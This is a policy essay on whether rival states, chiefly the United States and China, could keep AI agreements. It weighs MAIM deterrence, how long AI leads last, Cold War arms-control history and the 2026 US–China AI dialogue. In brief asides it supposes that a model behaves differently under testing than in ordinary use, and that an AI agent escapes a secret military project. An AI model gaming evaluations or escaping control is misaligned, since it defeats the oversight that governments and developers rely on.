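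Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, where the attack comes before the weapon exists. The paper says that MAIM could work without a treaty, but that inspections would make it more stable.

Critics doubt that the two countries could see each other's progress well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A state that missed a more important breakthrough would respond too late, and one that mistook a national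 cloud computing project for a race to superintelligence might attack for no reason. If each side feared the other was about to make such a mistake, both would have a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The original proposal adds that the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Intelligence agencies could perhaps provide enough information for a crude threat against a very large data centre, but probably not enough for a threat against a particular research method.

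The red line is also hard to draw because companies automate AI research gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one justifies an attack. MIRI adds that by the time AI has completely taken over research, a rival would have almost no time left to respond.

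Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time, because most projections suggest that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has yet used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. The comparison is weak, though, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas even a company's own managers might disagree about whether people still played a meaningful part in its research. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip production or the computing power that developers gather in data centres. Spies could monitor these more easily, but states would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

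Another objection is that the penalty is too small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. The threat of destruction therefore gives the state little reason to stop. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the few war games MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them.

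Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. A state under threat would have to spend money on defences and might choose less dangerous research methods. If it continued anyway, its rivals would learn how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they amount to delay, which is a more modest goal than enforcing a ban.

Heavier penalties would deter more but would also make war more likely. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney think China might not dare to sabotage an American project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes. This puts MAIM in conflict with another AI security standard, SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states.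 A laboratory that reached SL5 would be much harder for a rival to disable quietly. Hendrycks and Khoja do advise states to avoid defences that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

They also argue that the danger of war comes from building superintelligence, and that agreed steps would give governments chances to back down. That is a fair reply if superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it would. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a state with AGI could not rely on destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. It could never rehearse the attack realistically, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect its systems from networks. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection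 that a government might still attack if it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain such an ability.

### How long an AI lead lasts

If rivals catch up quickly, states have less to fear from breakout and less reason to threaten each other's data centres. Evidence from public models suggests that rivals do catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier put China about six months behind, and noted that it might close the gap by stealing weights.

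AI leads may well remain short. Katzke and Futerman argue that if progress is gradual, know-how will spread across borders and rivals will see a dangerous lead coming early enough to interfere. Arriving first may also matter less than using AI well. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries better at preventing and recovering from accidents could overtake an early leader.

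But these estimates come from today's open race, in which a company that falls behind keeps training, can study its competitors' products and can often read their research. Under a training cap, the honest state would have stopped training and the violator would have kept its methods secret, so catching up could take much longer than seven months.

Automated research could also make a short lead more valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress. The rival might reach the same point six months later, but by then the leader could have used its advantage. Past leads are a poor guide because nobody has yet had that kind of advantage. The nearest precedent is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945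 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

A close race can also make an agreement harder to keep. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, because a small sprint can then decide who wins. Governments might do better to reduce what the winner gains. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threatening preventive war. A state would have less to gain from breaking an agreement if it knew that its rival could withstand coming second.

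Better measurements could show how serious breakout is. Laboratories could privately record when they first reached a particular ability, so that researchers could compare those dates instead of release dates. The comparison would be most informative while AI was taking over more of the research. If laboratories kept reproducing each other's unpublished advances within a few months, a violator's lead would probably be short. If the gap between laboratories grew with each generation of models, penalties after the fact would become less useful.

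Researchers also need to know what a state could do with a lead of a given length. They could build a realistic copy of a military network and have one team defend it with a six-month-old model while another attacked it with the newest one. If the defenders usually held out, a six-month lead would look less like a breakout, at least in cyberwarfare. If the attackers nearly always got in and could disable the systems a country needed to retaliate, six months might be long enough to escape punishment.

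## Which arms control agreements held between enemies

Rival states have often had to respond to each other's breaches of agreements on other weapons. Some of these agreements lasted for decades, and others failed almost at once. The difference depended partly on whether the other side could see a breach, what happened to the violator, and how much military advantage each side gave up by signing.

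Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed the history of arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and concluded that success depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering and instability it could cause if their enemies had it too. To make a limit work, they need a clear line between what it allows and forbids, the ability to comply, some way to check on each other, and cooperation from every country that matters. Agreement is easier when fewer countries have to cooperate.

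*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states mostly rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control agreements. It also warns that these agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology, or when one defection gives others a reason to defect too.

### American and Russian nuclear limits

From 1972 to 2026, at least one treaty always limited the missiles or missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia).

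| Agreement | In force | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | Never | 2,250 launchers and bombers each | The US Senate never approved it; Reagan dropped its limits in 1986 |
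| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew after a Russian breach |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 launchers and bombers each | Expired |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Expired |

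Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit inspectors in 1972, so their first agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries spent the 1970s fitting more of them to each missile.

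Satellites detected the clearest Soviet breach. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help guide defensive missiles. In 1983 the United States spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. It later refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar, which was unfinished and had given it no advantage. It wanted the new treaty more than it wanted the radar.

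The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later tested a cruise missile that broke the ban, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the breach and kept the missile. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a formerly banned missile less than three weeks later.

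So Russia's penalty was to face new American missiles, five years after the accusation. China gave Washington another reason to leave. It had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned, so by staying in, the United States was giving up more than it had in 1987.

New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Both countries used all 18 in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of events such as a bomber leaving its home country.

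The inspections worked by sampling. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. If they checked ten missiles at random each year, they would have about a 65 percent chance each year of catching a country that had overloaded one missile in ten, but less than a 10 percent chance if it had overloaded one in a hundred. Sampling could expose a large build-up but would probably miss a small one. This was good enough, because a country with 1,550 deployed warheads gains very little from a few more.

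Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He said Russia would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The United States responded by withholding its data and keeping Russian inspectors out, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

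Even so, Russia seems to have roughly kept to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the State Department found "with high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number". The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that, without inspections, the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance in three consecutive annual reports.

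One explanation is that both countries had spare warheads in storage. If Russia had loaded more onto its missiles, the United States could have done the same, and Russia would have been no better off. Satellites could also still watch silos and bombers. But Russia was fighting an expensive war and may not have wanted to deploy more warheads, so the case is only moderate evidence that a limit can survive without inspections.

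New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" now, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States wants China to join. China refuses until the United States and Russia make substantial cuts, because it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

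In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits or timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

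A cap on AI compute that froze the United States and China at their existing levels would resemble the nuclear arms control offer that China has rejected for years.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons, but they promise to pursue disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. In return, all other members promise not to build any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their civilian nuclear work.

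The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. They gave up very little, since neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material that a country declares, put seals and cameras on it, and check whether any is missing. They try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, early enough for other governments to respond. The system works much better for declared material than for secret plants. Iraq ran a hidden enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they learned its size only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted the optional Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium,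 a test that would have no equivalent in data centres.

Violators have met very different fates:

- **North Korea:** In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium samples didn't match its declaration. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Severe UN sanctions have not made it disarm.
- **Libya:** It gave up a secret programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and months of talks with Britain and the United States.
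- **Iran:** An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002. Sanctions helped to produce a deal in 2015 that limited enrichment, but the United States left it in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

North Korea is the clearest historical case of breakout. Once it had a bomb, other countries could no longer stop it easily, and sanctions could only make it poorer.

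The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today, though American promises to defend countries like Japan and West Germany probably account for part of the difference. Relations between the treaty's members are getting worse. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

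The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence that rival states would keep an AI agreement than its large membership suggests. It shows that two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, could cooperate to restrain other countries, but the treaty has never made either of them give up a weapon they wanted to keep.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, made great powers destroy weapons. It bans chemical weapons completely. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes, mostly Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction.

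Each side gave up only a small advantage. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can carry gas back to the army that released it. Both countries also had nuclear weapons to deter each other, and old chemical shells were expensive and dangerous to store.

OPCW inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, which could make weapons as well as pesticides or plastics. The chemical industry helped design these inspections so that they would protect trade secrets. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host can't refuse, though it may cover up equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. No country has ever asked for one, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a sensitive site.

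Syria was the first serious test of what happens to violators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks it agreed on a plan with Russia under which Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria did not declare everything. In April 2017 its forces used sarin again and killed more than 80 people, according to a joint UN–OPCW investigation. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it held responsible. That November, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members took away Syria's vote in 2021.

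A credible threat of force therefore got rid of most of Syria's stockpile, but once Russia was protecting Syria, other members could do little to remove the rest. They can do even less when a great power breaks the rules itself. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council. Russia remains a member of the convention, and the United States has since accused it of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

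### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that appeared civilian, and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but outside scientists disagreed about the evidence for years.

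The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, without ever being penalised for violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

Members spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The trade-off between transparency and security prevented inspections even though almost every country supported the ban.

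The convention has been of some use. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and many probably don't want them. But a state that did want them could hide them in ordinary-looking laboratories for two decades.

### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

Governments have come closest to a treaty on military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree on treaty negotiations, Anews reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

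The next one opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines and that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

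Early on 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Members would again need consensus to adopt it.

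About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press. Russia led the resistance, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian's account in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. International Business Times UK, citing NPR, instead lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. China was open to a new protocol.

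Allies do not necessarily agree on military AI more easily than rivals do. The United States sided with Russia against Ireland, Mexico and Brazil. According to the Guardian, several of the United States' closest allies also wanted to avoid a binding rule.

China's openness to a ban may mean less than it seems. In a 2018 paper, China defined the weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A ban on such weapons would place almost no restrictions on China's army.

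American behaviour in Geneva also casts doubt on the agreement Bessent described to keep people involved in major military operations. According to Antena 3, American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control but wouldn't commit to a binding treaty. 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"* reports that earlier in the year, American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement for a person to verify targets from the draft text. The two rules cover different decisions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, if Washington resists a written rule about individual targets, it may not want a strict one about whole operations either.

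The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Countries did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. In 2021 diplomats warned Anews that a ban would be of little use unless the countries developing autonomous weapons joined. A treaty without them could still make the weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the rivals most worried about each other.

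### Missiles, software and chips

A sceptic could accept this history but deny that it applies to AI. A missile is a large object that an army has to build and keep somewhere. Software can be copied in minutes and hidden on a pocket-sized device, and the same program might work in a hospital and an air force. An army can cut up a bomber in front of inspectors, but deleting a model in front of them wouldn't prove it was gone, since the owner could have kept a copy. On this view, AI is most like biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing under a ban that had no inspections.

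The usual reply is that inspectors can count hardware. Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was unlikely to succeed, but listed restrictions on computing infrastructure among the ways states might verify narrower limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also finds plausible similarities with nuclear inspections, which must cover governments and companies, protect sensitive information and track materials with civilian uses throughout a country. It adds that states would probably tolerate less expense and intrusion in checks on AI, because they don't yet take its dangers as seriously as those of nuclear weapons.

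Counting chips would be a much bigger job than counting missiles. New START covered at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, each with a unique identification number. Epoch AI counted millions of frontier AI chips but could not place most of them in a particular data centre. But inspectors would only need to find groups of chips large enough for a forbidden training run.

The bigger difference is how much a small breach matters. Twenty extra Russian warheads would not have changed anything important, so New START's 18 inspections a year were enough. A single hidden training run could matter a great deal if it produced a model far better than any other. A compute agreement would therefore need more reliable inspections than New START had, even though the objects it covers are harder to count.

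The reply also does not apply once training is over. A finished model can run on far fewer chips than training it required, and the code that determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval takes up almost no space. The sceptic is largely right about the standards that depend on what software does.

### The treaty each AI standard most resembles

**Limiting compute** most resembles the NPT's safeguards. In both cases inspectors have to track a specialised material through civilian industry and worry most about undeclared sites. But a compute cap would have to restrain the great powers, whereas the NPT lets them keep their arsenals. In that respect it would be more like New START. It would also be harder to agree than New START, which the United States and Russia signed when their forces were already roughly equal.

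Chemical Weapons Convention inspections of commercial plants are the best model for **testing before release**. Chemical companies accepted inspectors because the rules protected their trade secrets, and AI companies might accept testing for the same reason. However, the inspectors work from an agreed list of dangerous chemicals and can test a sample for them. Governments have no such list of dangerous AI abilities, and a model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

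**Incident notification** would most resemble reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members have agreed to report unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks the reports, and in most years since 1987 fewer than half of the members submitted any. The Soviet Union lied about the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk because the truth would have exposed its secret biological weapons program. If an AI agent escaped from a secret Chinese or American military project, the government responsible would have the same reason to lie. Most incidents at commercial laboratories would reveal much less, so governments might report those more honestly.

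**Protecting model weights** involves two different problems, keeping them from criminals and terrorists and keeping them from a rival state's spies. A promise to do the first resembles the NPT article under which nuclear powers promise not to give their weapons to anyone else. Each government has its own reasons to comply, and none of the five official nuclear powers lets inspectors check that its warheads are secure. No arms control treaty obliges a state to keep out its rival's spies, as SL5 would.

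**Keeping humans in command of military decisions** also resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, but the conditions are less favourable. A state could break either rule inside a closed building, and outsiders might learn of it only from a defector. In 1972 most generals thought germs were slow and unreliable weapons, so few minded giving them up. Many commanders today expect AI to help them act faster than the enemy, so they would be giving up something they want. They may still keep people in command for their own reasons, such as the fear that a machine will start a war by mistake.

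## Rules that rivals keep because both gain

A government that fears an accidental war has its own reason to keep officers in command, even if no rival makes it do so. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept several rules for similar reasons of self-interest, without inspectors or penalties. Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI would have to work the same way, because none of it has a known means of enforcement.

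### Why some promises need no penalty

A state has no reason to cheat if it would gain less by cheating than it would expect to lose later. If it would gain nothing, it has no reason to cheat even when nobody could detect a breach. Poor detection is enough when the gain is small. In the earlier example, where the violator lost 9 units when the agreement collapsed, a detection chance of just over 1 percent would deter a state from cheating to gain 0.1 units.

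Cheating can be pointless for several reasons. Two captains who meet in a narrow channel both want to know which side the other will take, and one who ignores the convention endangers his own ship. A government whose nuclear weapon goes off by accident will probably harm its own people first. A government may even benefit from helping an enemy prevent such an accident, since the enemy might mistake the explosion for an attack.

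These rules can still fail if officials neglect them or if one side decides that danger is useful because the other side fears it more. Penalties do little to reduce neglect, but regular contact can help.

### Hotlines and encounters at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963. Each side wrote in its own language by teleprinter, and operators sent test messages every hour.

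The two countries encrypted their messages with commercially available machines and random keys that they used only once. Neither had to reveal its own secret codes, so the hotline largely avoided the transparency-security trade-off.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet government could not make him tell the truth, but he wanted it to believe him, and a lie would have made his next message less useful.

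The 1963 agreement did not require either leader to send a message. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That promise is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel.

American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep well clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The agreement had no penalties, but officers from both navies met every year to review incidents in private, and dangerous encounters became rarer.

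The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where each had a right to be. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

China and the United States have had more trouble with similar arrangements. In 2014 and 2015 they agreed on rules for safe encounters between their ships and aircraft, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world and had its own ships to protect from reckless American captains. But China mostly wants American surveillance planes to stay away from its coast, and safer flights would be easier to continue.

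Chinese leaders have also broken off contact to show displeasure. They cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A crisis channel is most useful when relations are worst, so this is a bad sign for an AI hotline.

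### Helping a rival lock up its weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, and American scientists discussed it with their Soviet counterparts.

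Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, examined this case and later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that whether rivals help each other depends on how much technical detail the help requires, as well as on a shared interest in safety. The early locks were simple, so Americans could explain the principle without revealing how their warheads worked, and Soviet engineers could then build their own locks.

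More advanced locks are harder to share. Engineers build them deep into the weapon so that a thief cannot bypass them, so explaining the lock may require explaining the weapon too. The recipient might also have to describe its own warheads to get useful advice. Ding finds that such transfers need scientists on both sides who already know and trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists built such ties in the 1990s. When Chinese scientists asked for help with locks in the same decade, the United States declined.

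Even when one state offers security help, the other may refuse it. After 2001 the United States reportedly spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. But Pakistani officials were wary of American locks, partly because they feared the locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons.

The largest programme of this kind began in 1991, when the US Congress approved money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The United States paid for fences, sensors and safer railway cars for moving warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia. But Russia kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive sites, which delayed the work there. Russia also badly needed the money then, unlike China today. It ended most of the cooperation on its own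 territory after the two countries' dispute over Crimea.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China followed a similar course. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that it covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security, and that China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed the official work, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Both governments still have a strong interest in keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, but that did not protect the cooperation when their relationship worsened.

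RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to suggest that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, and that contacts between experts now could make cooperation possible later. Because some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable, RAND considers risk management protocols and incident reporting a "safer bet" than technical cooperation.

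### Which AI safety research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines the technical side in more detail. They judge each area of research by four risks:

- It could advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information about other matters, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
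- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then compare four areas of work and consider verification methods and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

**Verification methods** let one party check another's claims about an AI system or its chips. Research on how to measure the computing power used in a training run, for example, probably doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. A partner could still build a secret way to fake compliance into the tools, a risk similar to the hidden switch that Pakistani officials feared. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

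**Protocols** are written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. Writing down what both sides already know reveals little, and two countries could agree on what a secure system must do while keeping their own defences secret. Countries may still try to turn a standard to their own advantage.

**Infrastructure** includes shared computing centres and software for research. The centres carry more risk than software for running ordinary tests, because a centre that can run large safety experiments can also train dangerous models.

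**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do. To find a model's most dangerous abilities, testers have to learn how to get the best performance from it, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. The tests may also contain secrets, especially if they concern cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tests for false or biased answers are much easier to share.

Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by their judgement of risk and do not compare how much good cooperation in each would do. Verification research might be safe to share and still lead to nothing if neither government wanted a limit to verify. They do show that some cooperation is normal. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, though their governments have cooperated far less.

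### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi held the first American–Chinese summit that covered AI. Officials held a separate meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the White House announced that the two presidents had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Bucknall and colleagues, like some news reports, describe that agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. The White House's wording allows a country to use AI to analyse radar warnings of a missile attack while leaving the decision to its president, but the broader version might not.

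The Trump administration took up the subject again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" that the two leaders had reached on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The spokesperson did not explain what the consensus was.

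#### The September dialogue and channel

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House's fact sheet on Xi's September visit to Washington announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next meeting would take place by November. China also confirmed the plan for a channel.

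The published American terms create a channel for warnings but do not require either state to use it. In that respect they are weaker than the 1971 American–Soviet promise to report nuclear accidents. The Straits Times reports that when the two presidents agreed to the channel, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two governments even described their agreement on vocabulary differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American "choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Nobody's security depends on this term, but the discrepancy is a reason for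 caution when an agreement appears only in an American account.

The channel does not seem to be operating yet. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it works. The exchange of testing methods he expected and talks on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" were also still plans.

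The planned exchange on testing covers one area that Bucknall and colleagues rank as easier and one they rank as harder. Officials could, without revealing much, compare how they record results or decide when a model needs testing. But if they compared the best ways to draw out a model's ability to break into computers, each side might teach the other to build a better weapon.

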